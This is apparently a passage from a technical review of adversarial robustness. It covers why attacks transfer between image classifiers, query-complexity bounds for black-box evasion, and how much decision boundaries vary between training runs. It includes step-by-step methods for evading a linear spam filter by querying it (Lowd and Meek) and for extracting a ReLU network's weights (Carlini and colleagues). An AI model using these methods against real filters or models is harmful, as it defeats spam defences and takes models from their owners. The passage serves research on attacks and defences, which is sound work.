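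The rotation argument in Stevinson and colleagues' work on superposition is a special case of this proof, because rotating the hidden layer and its readout together leaves the function of their linear networks unchanged. Networks trained on the ring-shaped data learned nearly identical functions, while those trained on the independent data learned functions that agreed on most ordinary inputs but had different weak points. Superposition could explain why functions agree or disagree away from the data, which the proof alone does not explain.

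### Which predictions differ

Much of the evidence fits more than one account. All of them predict some gradient alignment between networks trained on similar data. Gorton and Lewis can also explain the seemingly mislabelled training sets, by supposing that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, so that experiment doesn't distinguish between non-robust features and superposition. The table lists some cases where the accounts, in their simplest forms, differ.

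| Case | Non-robust features | Superposition | Input–output agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no crowded layer | Vulnerable if the data contain fragile patterns | Safe from interference | No prediction |
| Same data and accuracy, different arrangement of features | Attacks transfer if both use the same patterns | Attacks fail to transfer | Depends on agreement away from the data |
| Same data and design, different training method | Attacks transfer if the patterns are useful to both | Depends on the arrangement | Attacks transfer if the functions match |
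| Perturbation of an inner layer | No prediction | Transfers only if the directions match | Usually fails to transfer |

Existing results on simple models address the first case. The linear classifiers tested by Tramèr and colleagues and the logistic regressions tested by Demontis and colleagues have no hidden layer in which to crowd features, yet they were vulnerable and shared adversarial inputs with other models. Superposition therefore can't fully explain transfer. In the artificial task, the second case favours superposition, but the task's data seem to contain no fragile patterns, since the network without a narrow layer had no adversarial examples. The task therefore doesn't test what happens when both causes are present.

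Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between models trained with different methods, which is evidence against the idea that similar data alone produce shared weaknesses. Their result doesn't show whether non-robust features or superposition explains those weaknesses, because a different training objective could change both which patterns a network uses and how it arranges them.

Adversarially trained networks appear to share more weaknesses than ordinary ones, even though they should have fewer non-robust features and less superposition, which might be expected to have the opposite effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to similar regions of an image even when their designs differ. The similarity is near zero between ordinary classifiers, and between an ordinary classifier and a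 robust one. Among the robust classifiers, a plain iterated attack transferred about as well as OPS, one of the strongest transfer attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers in the same way and found that adversarial images made with adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than those made with ordinary ones.

Both accounts can explain this after the fact. A network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer left to rely on, and with less crowding, the seed may have less influence on how the network arranges them. But neither account predicts how much transfer should rise. The pattern also doesn't hold for every target. In Jiang and Chen's tests, a strongly adversarially trained surrogate was little better than an ordinary one for attacking an ordinary transformer.

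A more decisive experiment would vary the amount of superposition throughout an image classifier while keeping its training data and accuracy the same, then measure vulnerability and transfer. Stevinson and colleagues use narrow layers to vary superposition only near the output, and the narrowest layers reduce accuracy in their CIFAR-10 transformers. However, their artificial task shows that the data can determine how much the random seed matters, and therefore how much entropy the decision boundary has over repeated training runs.

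## Entropy of the decision boundary and the number of queries an attack needs

An attacker who knows the task and the learning algorithm still doesn't know which decision boundary a particular training run produced. Queries provide that information, so an attacker should need more of them when the boundary varies more between runs. Głuch and Urbanke proved a theorem that formalizes this idea. Earlier researchers had counted the queries needed to evade simpler classifiers, but hadn't considered how those classifiers were trained.

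### Evading a filter without mapping its boundary

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who tests messages by sending them to an account behind the target's spam filter. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. They also have an ideal message, and each change to it makes it less useful to them. They want the most useful version that gets through.

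Suppose the filter is linear, which means that it adds up weighted features of the message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any value, the spammer can work out the weights in three steps:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted one. At some point the label flips, so the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. With n features, this takes at most n queries.
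2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the message is almost exactly on the decision boundary, then move it one unit away.
3. From there, change each of the other features in turn until the label flips. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight.

The lowest-cost evasion then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attack takes about one line search per feature.

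In real spam filters, most features record whether a word is present or absent, so the line searches no longer work. Even deciding whether a feature can affect the label is NP-complete, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. But Lowd and Meek found a method that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes count equally. The spammer starts from the accepted message and repeatedly undoes one of its differences from the ideal message, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the result still gets past the filter.

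They tested this method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Between 16% and 28% of attacks, depending on the filter, failed to find a starting point, and the table gives medians for the rest.

| Filter | Words the spammer may add or remove | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
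| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |

The shorter word list cut the number of queries by a factor of 10 or more and required only a few more changes. Searching a small, well-chosen subspace helps an attacker of an image classifier in the same way.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended these results to any classifier whose blocked inputs, or whose accepted inputs, form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They showed that an attacker can find a nearly minimal evasion without learning the boundary. Suppose that the blocked set is convex and that the size of a change is the sum of the amounts by which it alters each feature. In D dimensions, the changes of size at most C form a solid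 with 2D corners, each of which alters a single feature up or down by C. If the filter blocks every corner, then by convexity it also blocks everything between them, so no evasion of size C or less exists. If one corner gets through, the attacker has an evasion of size C. The attacker can therefore use a binary search over C to find an evasion close to the smallest possible.

With L steps in the binary search, the best version of this attack takes on the order of L + √L·D queries, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than D. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D. The attack needs far fewer because it only has to find one good point.

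The norm also matters. If the attacker measures changes by L2 distance and the blocked set is convex, Nelson and colleagues proved that coming within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest change can take at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D−2)/2)

queries. For ε = 1, which allows a change twice as large as necessary, this is about 1.3 million queries in 100 dimensions. The attacker has to rule out a nearby escape in every direction, and a blocked point in one direction rules out little in the others.

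For some small neural networks, an attacker can reconstruct the whole function. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) shows how to do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

These results require a method that works on every classifier in a family, even if training is very unlikely to produce the worst one. Nelson and colleagues state that the training data and the learning method are irrelevant in their setting. Deep networks can represent such a wide range of boundaries that we can infer little from the worst case about the boundaries training produces.

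### What Głuch and Urbanke's attacker knows

Głuch and Urbanke instead treat the classifier as the outcome of a random process. Someone draws a training sample and runs a learning algorithm on it, perhaps with some random bits, to get a classifier f. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not the sample or the random bits. If they knew those too, they could repeat the training, obtain the same classifier and attack it without any queries.

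The classifier has two classes, so each query gets a yes-or-no answer. After at most q queries, the attacker must choose a perturbation map p, which assigns every possible input x an altered version p(x) within L2 distance ε of x. The attacker cannot query again to correct the map.

Let AR(f, p) be the share of inputs that f misclassifies after the map has altered them, and let AR(f, ε) be the share that a white-box attacker could get misclassified with the same limit. The attack succeeds if

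AR(f, p) ≥ ½ · AR(f, ε)

The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds in at least 99% of training runs. The one-half and the 99% are conventional choices, and the general definition lets them vary.

Głuch and Urbanke modelled this definition on attacks like that of Papernot and colleagues, who used their queries to train a surrogate and then made adversarial inputs without querying the target again. The definition fits less well with attacks such as HopSkipJump and RayS, which send new queries for every image and don't produce a rule for altering other images. The two kinds of query count measure different things, because a perturbation map might take far more queries to find but then work on a million images without further queries.

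*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses another definition, in which the attacker must find an adversarial input wherever one exists, and the number of queries depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to alter. It proves that, in some cases, if an attacker needs only polynomially many queries, there is a way to learn a robust classifier from a modest sample.

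Głuch and Urbanke define success relative to what a white-box attacker could achieve. If nobody can fool a classifier within the limit, its query complexity is zero, because an attacker needs only half of the white-box attacker's success, which is also zero. A low query complexity is therefore a concern only if the classifier is vulnerable in the first place.

### The theorem and its proof

Choose one perturbation map in advance and train the classifier many times. The map will succeed on some share of the training runs. Let P be the largest share that any single map can reach. Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker who may fail in a share κ of the runs needs at least

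q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / P)

queries.

The proof counts the perturbation maps the attack can produce. The attacker's method fixes the first query and then the next query for each possible answer, so the possible sequences of queries form a binary tree. After q queries the tree has at most 2^q leaves, each holding one perturbation map, and the answers only select one of these maps. Each map succeeds on at most a share P of the training runs, so together they succeed on at most a share 2^q · P. For the attack to succeed in a share 1 − κ of the runs, 2^q · P must be at least 1 − κ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

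Suppose no fixed map succeeds on more than a fraction P = 2⁻²⁰ of training runs, or about one in a million. With κ = 0.01, the bound is log₂(0.99 × 2²⁰) = 19.99, so the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If P is 2⁻⁴⁰, the attacker needs at least 40, because each additional query can at most double the number of maps the attacker can choose from.

Głuch and Urbanke's own proof uses entropy more directly. It treats the attacker's end point as a random variable. By a standard result, identifying the value of a random variable with yes-or-no questions takes, on average, at least as many questions as its entropy in bits. The end point's entropy is at least log₂((1 − κ)/P), because no end point can account for too large a share of the successful runs.

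The entropy log₂(1/P) depends on the single best guess, whereas Shannon entropy averages over all outcomes. It also includes only the uncertainty that matters to an attack. Two training runs might produce boundaries that differ in thousands of small details but share one large weakness. A single map would then work on both, and the attacker would need no extra queries to deal with the differences.

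The same counting argument applies to targets that give more informative answers. A classifier with 1,000 labels can answer each query in 1,000 ways, so the tree has up to 1,000^q end points and the lower bound falls by a factor of about 10. If the target returns detailed confidence scores, one answer could in principle distinguish very many maps, so the bound becomes very weak.

### Nearest neighbour

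Applying the theorem requires showing that no fixed map works on many training runs. Głuch and Urbanke first did this for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Their inputs lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class. The segments are m units long and a distance z apart. The training sample has about m points per segment, so neighbouring points are about one unit apart on average.

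Mistakes come from gaps in the sample. If a stretch of the upper line has no training points, an input in the middle of it may be closer to a training point on the lower line and get the wrong label. The attacker may move inputs by z/10. Moving an input that far straight towards the other line is enough to cause a mistake if the nearest training point on its own line is more than about 0.89z away, so the gap around it must be at least 1.79z long. For z = 3, only about one gap in 200 is that long, and the positions of these long gaps differ from sample to sample.

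Because the classifier's rule is local, a query in one place gives almost no information about gaps elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, if z is large enough, the probability that a fixed map does nearly as well as a white-box attacker shrinks exponentially with m. By the theorem, the attacker then needs a number of queries at least proportional to m. They conjecture a similar result in higher dimensions.

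The proof covers only attackers who must do nearly as well as the white-box attacker, which means reaching a share 1 − λ of its success, where λ depends on z. It doesn't cover the share of one half used in the main definition. An attacker can do quite well with no queries by moving every input straight towards the opposite line. A rough calculation, which ignores gaps in that line, suggests that for z = 3 this blind attack has about four-fifths of the white-box attacker's success. The many queries are needed only for the remaining success, which comes from also moving inputs sideways towards the middle of each long gap.

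### A straight line

Now suppose that the learning algorithm must separate the same two lines of points with a straight boundary. The attacker can use one binary search to find where the boundary passes between the lines at the left end, and another to find where it passes between them at the right end. These two points determine the whole boundary. Ten queries per search locate each point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the lines, so 20 queries are enough whether the sample has a thousand points or a million.

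The data are the same as before, and both classifiers get nearly all inputs right. However, the attacker has to learn only two independent facts for the straight line, compared with a number proportional to m for the gaps. A support vector machine places a straight boundary as far as possible from both classes. With a large sample, this boundary runs almost exactly midway between the lines, so no change of z/10 can reach it.

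Głuch and Urbanke conclude that query complexity is closely connected to a classifier's degrees of freedom, but they haven't found the exact relationship. Query complexity can be far higher than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, so the VC dimension does not give that relationship.

### An ellipsoid between two spheres

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) introduced a task that is closer to the high-dimensional problems of image classification. Every input lies on one of two spheres in d dimensions with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one 1.3. The "quadratic network" has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid:

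α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1

Here z₁ to z_d are an input's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. The network makes no mistakes if every α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. An α above 1 makes the ellipsoid cut into the inner sphere along that axis, and an α below 0.59 makes it reach beyond the outer sphere.

After training on a million examples, the ellipsoid was badly distorted along most axes. A random input has only a small component along each axis, so the distortions almost always average out. For a network with d = 500, the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A white-box attacker could get about half of inputs misclassified by moving them towards the distorted axes, with changes of L2 size 0.18.

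An attacker who hasn't queried the network doesn't know where those axes point. The data look the same from every direction, so a learning algorithm with no preferred direction is equally likely to give the ellipsoid any orientation. Głuch and Urbanke therefore attribute the entropy to symmetry here and to locality in the nearest-neighbour classifier. Randomness in the algorithm is another source of entropy. Their paper *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a defence that deliberately adds such randomness.

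Describing an ellipsoid with a fixed centre takes d axis lengths and d(d − 1)/2 angles, or 125,250 numbers when d = 500. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that on the order of d² queries are enough to attack it. For the lower bound, they replaced the ellipsoid's errors with a much simpler set, a single round cap covering 1% of one of the spheres and centred on a random direction. They set the perturbation limit at about 2.3/√d so that a white-box attacker could move half of that sphere into the cap.

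The proof compares two caps whose centres are almost perpendicular. An attacker can move some inputs into either cap but not into the region where the caps overlap. A fixed map must send each of those inputs to one cap or the other, so it can't do nearly as well as a white-box attacker on both. A map that works for one cap therefore fails for every cap at an angle between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees to it. In high dimensions almost all pairs of directions are that close to perpendicular, so the map works on an exponentially small share of the possible caps. The theorem then gives a bound proportional to d, again only for attackers who must come close to the white-box result.

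The bound is proportional to d, but its constant is small. With the angles used in the proof, the bound is about 110 queries for d = 150,528, the dimension of a 224 by 224 colour image. For d = 500 it is useless, because about half of all directions lie outside that narrow range of angles. Głuch and Urbanke were interested in how the bound grows with d and did not try to find the best constant.

They also proved that a number of queries proportional to d is enough for the single cap. The attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages the ones that the classifier gets wrong. Their average gives the approximate direction of the cap's centre, and the map moves every input in that direction. HopSkipJump uses the same principle to estimate the boundary's normal.

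How far this applies to the trained network depends on another conjecture, that an ellipsoid with the same error rate is at least as hard to attack as the cap. The conjecture seems plausible because the ellipsoid has many distorted axes, while the cap has only one unknown direction. But more distorted axes also give the attacker more ways to succeed.

### A bound that grows with accuracy

Głuch and Urbanke also derived a bound that requires no geometry. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the share of inputs that a white-box attacker can get misclassified. Both must hold in at least 99% of training runs, δ as an upper limit and η as a lower one. Suppose also that every point within ε of the data gets the wrong label in at most a share C·δ of the runs. Then an attacker needs at least

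log₂(η / (3Cδ))

queries.

For a fixed map p and any input x, the classifier makes a mistake at p(x) in at most a fraction Cδ of training runs. Averaged over runs, the map therefore fools the classifier on at most a fraction Cδ of inputs. To succeed in a particular run, it must fool the classifier on at least a fraction η/2 of inputs. By Markov's inequality, this happens in at most a fraction 2Cδ/η of runs. Substituting this fraction for P in the theorem gives the bound, where the factor 3 covers the small allowances for failure.

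With C = 1 and η = ½, an error rate of 1% guarantees only that an attack needs at least 5 queries, and an error rate of one in a million guarantees at least 18. Each halving of the error rate adds one query to the bound. At the quadratic network's error rate of 10⁻²⁰, the bound is 64 queries, far below the roughly 250,000 suggested by the conjecture that order d² queries are enough.

Głuch and Urbanke present this as a reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. Their argument depends on different training runs making their mistakes in different places. If some altered picture of a panda fools half of all training runs, C·δ must be at least one half, and the bound falls below zero however accurate the classifier is on ordinary pictures. The bound is therefore useful only for learning algorithms whose adversarial inputs rarely transfer from one run to another.

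### Transfer as an attack with zero queries

The theorem also applies to an attacker who sends no queries. With q = 0, the tree has a single end point, so the attacker must choose one map before seeing any answer. An attacker who trains a surrogate with the target's learning algorithm, on the same kind of data, and relies on transfer is in this position, so their chance of success is at most P. If P is one in a million, this kind of transfer almost never works. Conversely, if it works in 99% of runs, P is at least 0.99 and the query complexity is zero.

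Głuch and Urbanke mention transfer only as a reason for their choice of definition, but their definition implies that reliable transfer between training runs is the same thing as very low entropy, counting only the uncertainty that matters to an attack. Explaining transfer by low entropy is therefore circular, since it leaves open why training runs share weaknesses. The reason has to come from the data, the design of the network or the training method. For instance, every run may learn the same fragile patterns or crowd features together in the same way.

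The equivalence applies only to transfer that meets this strict standard. If a white-box attacker can fool a network on every image and transferred images fool it on 30%, the transfer doesn't count as success because 30% is less than one half. That rate would still be enough for many attackers. The theorem also compares runs of a single learning algorithm, whereas many transfer tests use a surrogate of a different design. One can include those tests by treating the design as part of the random process, so that each run first draws a convolutional network or a transformer and then trains it. P then measures how well one map works across the whole mixture.

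In later work with other colleagues, Głuch studied attacks that must transfer much more widely. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a transferable attack as a way of producing inputs that fool every opponent with limited computing power. The opponent must get these inputs wrong at more than twice the error rate that ordinary learning achieves, and must be unable to tell them reliably from normal inputs. The attacker knows neither the opponent's network nor the learning algorithm.

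By the main theorem of that work, as restated in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), any task that a learner can master with limited computation has at least one of three things: a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies a model), a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. A watermark in this technical sense implies a transferable attack. Broad transfer can therefore be a property of the task, but the theorem does not determine which case applies to recognising photographs.

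### Why low entropy does not guarantee a cheap attack

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs, so a boundary with little entropy does not guarantee that few queries are enough. A small example, which is not in Głuch and Urbanke's paper, shows how far the true number can be above the bound.

Suppose a classifier has one weak direction, equally likely to be any of 1,024 perpendicular ones, and a permitted change fools it only along that direction. A fixed map could send half of the inputs along one direction and half along another, and it would reach half of the white-box success if either direction is the weak one. The best map therefore works on 2 runs in 1,024. The theorem gives log₂(0.99 × 512), or about 9 queries.

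Whether 9 queries are enough depends on how many directions one query can test. If one query could test 512 directions together, each answer would halve the list, and only two directions would be left after 9 answers. If each query tests a single direction, the attacker has to try them one at a time and needs 1,012 queries for a 99% chance of success.

The difference lies in how much the attacker learns from each answer. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. When the attacker tests one direction out of 1,024, the answer is almost certainly "no", and it carries about 0.011 bits on average. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which deals with attacks on language models, defines the information a query leaks more generally, as the mutual information between what the attacker observes and what they want to find out. Mutual information is the average number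 of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Lowd and Meek gave a more extreme example 15 years before the theorem. In it, a filter for messages with n yes-or-no features blocks everything except two messages. The spammer knows one of them, but the other is much closer to the message they want to send. Describing the filter takes only about 2n bits, yet the spammer can find the second message only by luck or by trying nearly all the possibilities. If every message were equally likely to be the second one, the theorem's bound for 30 features would be about 30 queries, while an exhaustive search could take about a billion.

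Low entropy therefore lets an attack succeed with few queries only if the attacker can also make informative queries. Image classifiers allow some of these. For example, HopSkipJump's queries near the decision boundary are informative because they are about equally likely to get either label. The theorem also allows the attacker unlimited computing power to choose each query, whereas a real attacker may be unable to find the best query even where it exists.

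Conversely, if an attacker succeeds with q yes-or-no queries, some fixed map must work on at least a fraction (1 − κ)/2^q of the training runs. With 10 queries, that is about one run in a thousand. The bound applies only if the attack produces a map for all inputs, so it does not follow from a query attack on a single photograph.

### Uncertainty between runs and complexity of shape

Researchers also use "entropy" to describe the shape of a single boundary. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds many points on a network's boundary by making adversarial examples, then uses principal component analysis to measure how widely they spread in each direction. Its complexity score is the Shannon entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. The score is zero if the boundary is a straight line and rises as the points spread more evenly over more directions. A circle would get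 a high score just for being round, so the method also computes scores for short sections of the boundary.

This score describes one trained network, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's entropy describes how networks differ from one training run to the next. Either can be high while the other is low. If an algorithm produced the same jagged boundary every time, the boundary would be complex, but an attacker could learn it by running the algorithm, without querying the target. A flat boundary is as simple as possible, but if training tilted it in a random direction each time, the attacker would have to use queries to find that direction in d-dimensional space.

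The curvature measurements on trained networks therefore do not show how much entropy their boundaries have. Flatness helps an attacker use the answers to queries, but knowing that a boundary is flat is not enough to predict the direction of its normal. Measuring how much an attacker could know about that direction before the first query requires training the same network repeatedly and comparing the results.

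## Whether trained networks have low-entropy boundaries

Głuch and Urbanke suggest that neural networks may be far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against an attacker with few queries. However, they proved their bounds for artificial tasks and did not establish the boundary entropy of deep networks that classify photographs. The evidence on that is indirect, and most of it comes from researchers who retrained networks for other reasons, such as to explain why very large networks generalise well.

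### How much the boundary moves between training runs

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks that started from different random weights. They chose 500 planes in the space of images, each defined by three photographs, and had two networks label 2,500 points on each plane in a region around its photographs. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that both networks label the same way.

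The table gives the average score between runs of the same design. Adam and SGD are common training algorithms, and SAM modifies SGD to favour weights around which the loss stays low.

| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
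| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

More accurate networks tend to be more reproducible, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences, since MLP-Mixer is more accurate than the transformer but less reproducible. The most reproducible network in the study was the widest, a residual network with 30 times the usual number of filters per layer. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar boundaries. The boundaries of the transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from the convolutional ones and from each other.

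These scores show that much of the boundary is predictable to someone who knows the design, as Głuch and Urbanke's attacker does. The scores are hard to convert into entropy, partly because they have no clear baseline. Two networks that label all three photographs correctly will agree near each photograph, even if they divide the space between the photographs very differently.

The score is also too coarse for the distances that matter to an attacker. If the 2,500 points form a 50 by 50 grid, the spacing between neighbouring points is about one fortieth of the distance between two photographs. CIFAR-10 photographs are typically more than 10 apart in L2, so the spacing is at least about 0.25. In Paiton and colleagues' tests, perturbations of that size fooled an ordinary network on almost every image. Two boundaries could therefore differ by the length of an adversarial perturbation with little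 effect on the score.

### Agreement on single inputs

In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) define a boundary's variability, AV, as the probability that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds give a random input different labels. If a share pᵢ of training runs gives an input the label i, two runs agree on it with probability Σ pᵢ². The negative logarithm of this sum is the collision entropy, a relative of Shannon entropy. On this basis, Lei and colleagues describe the boundaries of neural networks as having low entropy.

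They trained each of their main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 set-ups ten times and compared the labels the resulting networks gave to 100,000 generated images. Variability fell as training went on and was lower with larger training sets, but adversarial training raised it considerably. In most of these experiments, variability closely followed the error rate on test images.

That last result is largely unavoidable, because two accurate networks can't disagree often. Lei and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average error rate R, which one can rearrange as

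AV ≤ 1 − (1 − R)²

If two training runs each have a 5% error rate on ordinary images, they can disagree on at most 10% of those images. This bound doesn't apply to adversarially altered images, on which networks are often wrong. Low variability on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence about the parts of the boundary that an attacker uses.

Variability is also measured separately for each input, whereas the entropy of a boundary depends on how its parts vary together. Suppose a two-class network has a 1% chance of misclassifying each of 1,000 regions of the input space. Two training runs then classify any given region differently about 2% of the time, and the entropy for that region is 0.08 bits. This variability is the same whether the errors always occur together or occur independently, but the entropy for all 1,000 regions is 0.08 bits in the first case and 81 bits in the second.

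This measure also leaves out part of what the attacker doesn't know, because Lei and colleagues keep the training sample fixed between runs, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's attacker knows neither the seed nor the sample. Somepalli and colleagues varied the sample while keeping the starting weights fixed, and found that reproducibility depended on network width in much the same way as when they varied the weights.

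### Shared training paths

Networks also resemble one another while they are learning. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 networks in 2,296 configurations, which differed in design, size, training method and starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, for a total of 151,407 models.

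They described each model by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for all 50,000 training images, which makes each model a point in a space of 450,000 independent dimensions. They measured how far apart the models' predictions were and looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved these distances. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure, by a measure similar to explained variance, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. For the 10,000 test images, the figures were 63% and 95%.

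The network's design affected its path most, and the starting weights made little difference. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of a similar design but moved along it faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the path of the others. Networks of the same design also tended to make the same mistakes on test images.

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), which analyses linear networks mathematically, attributes the low dimension to the task rather than to any lack of flexibility in the networks. If so, that is evidence for low entropy, because an attacker who knows the task can predict much of what the networks will learn.

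However, part of the similarity follows from the set-up. Nearly every network starts close to uniform guessing and most end close to the correct training labels, so a good deal of the variation between models is progress from guessing to correct labels. The set-up doesn't explain all of the similarity, because the networks also follow a common path that is not the shortest one between those points. The 5% of structure outside the top 50 dimensions on test images could also contain many bits, because it could include thousands of details that vary between runs.

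The most important limitation is that Mao and colleagues compared predictions only on unaltered images. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations show that networks of the same design can agree on nearly all unaltered images and still disagree on altered ones.

### Simple functions

According to theories of simplicity bias, training tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the training data, which is a reason to expect low entropy. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that once networks are large enough to fit the data perfectly, even larger ones can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description is enough to specify them.

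Compressibility would limit the entropy of trained networks. If one code, fixed in advance, could use at most K bits to describe any network that training might produce, the entropy of the trained network would be at most K bits. This bound would have to account for the attacker's uncertainty about both the training sample and the random seed.

Somepalli and colleagues' experiments with width fit this account. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, then trained versions of ResNet-18 with 1 to 64 filters in the first group of layers, where 64 is standard. At a width of about 10, where the network could only just fit most of the training data, the boundary broke up into many small regions that changed from run to run. At 64, the boundary was much smoother and more reproducible, so adding weights can evidently make the outcome of training easier to predict.

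A simple boundary can still be unpredictable, though. A flat boundary is simple, but if its tilt is random, specifying that tilt in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions takes about 25,000 bits at one byte per dimension. Simplicity reduces entropy substantially only if the data also determine which simple function the network learns.

### Measures of a single boundary

For the same reason, measuring the complexity of one trained network's boundary can't show how much entropy it has over many runs. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* tested its complexity score on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. Their scores averaged 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their test accuracies were 73.0%, 62.6% and 58.3%. The most accurate network had the lowest score, and so the simplest boundary. According to the paper, the score means nothing for a single model and can't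 be compared between data sets, so it can't be read as the number of bits an attacker has to learn.

*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) reports that the boundary between cats and dogs in a trained VGG-19 is almost a straight line, and that the complicated shapes that appeared late in training had vanished by the end. However, Yao's plots show the 512 features that the network computes just before its output, reduced to their two main directions of variation. The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of these features, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in the full feature space of every network of this kind, trained or not. The same boundary could have almost any shape in the space of images.

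Lei and colleagues propose measuring a boundary's complexity by finding the smallest share of the training images from which a new network can reproduce it to within a chosen rate of disagreement. A boundary that needs a smaller share counts as simpler. They found that a smaller share was enough when the training set was larger. But selecting those images requires the training set, which Głuch and Urbanke's attacker doesn't have. The measure shows how much of a known sample is redundant, but not how hard the boundary is to guess without that sample.

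### The limit set by the number of weights

A network's size limits its entropy. A network with N weights of b bits each can take at most 2^(bN) forms, so its entropy is at most bN bits, which it reaches when all forms are equally likely. The lower bound in Głuch and Urbanke's theorem can't exceed bN either, because an attacker could always guess the most likely network and use the best perturbation map for it.

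They apply similar reasoning to linear classifiers, whose boundaries need relatively few parameters, and conjecture that on natural tasks such classifiers resist only attackers whose number of queries is at most polynomial in the number of input dimensions. They were still studying how query complexity depends on the number of parameters in general.

For a large network, the limit is too high to explain why attacks need so few queries. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, or about 819 million bits at 32 bits per weight, yet Square Attack fooled it with a median of 11 queries. The limit allows an entropy of 10 bits as well as one of 819 million bits, so the number of weights gives no reason to expect so few queries to be enough.

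Different weights can also produce the same function, as *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes. For example, reordering the units in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the function. This lowers the limit only slightly. The 128! possible orders of a 128-unit layer account for about 716 bits, out of the 6.4 million bits in a network with 100,480 weights of 64 bits each.

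If the attacker knew the training sample, the random seed would set a much lower limit on the boundary's entropy. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if nothing else in the training were random, the boundary would have at most 32 bits of entropy, and the theorem could never guarantee that an attack needs more than 32 queries. But to use this, the attacker might have to train billions of networks, which the theorem allows but is impractical for real attackers. Low entropy in this sense would not explain attacks that need few queries and little computation either.

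### Recovering a whole network from its answers

An attacker with enough queries can sometimes work out the entire network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat this as a problem of code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. Their attack works on networks of ReLU units. The output of such a network is made of linear pieces, which meet wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker recovers one layer at a time:

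1. They search along straight lines for points where the slope of the output suddenly changes, which means that a unit is switching there.
2. At each such point, they measure the change in slope along every input coordinate. Each change is proportional to the weight that connects that input to the unit, so together the changes reveal the unit's weights up to a common factor.
3. Once they have the whole layer, including the signs of its weights, they can calculate what it does to any input and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

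*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) extends extraction to attackers who see only the predicted label. The table gives examples from both papers. "784-128-1" means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and one output.

| Network | Parameters | What the attacker sees | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Exact output | about 370,000 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Exact output | about 3.0 million |
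| 2048-4-1 | about 8,200 | Label only | 10.5 to 12 million |

The copies were very accurate. For the network with 100,480 parameters, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004 on any permitted input, and the attack took less than an hour.

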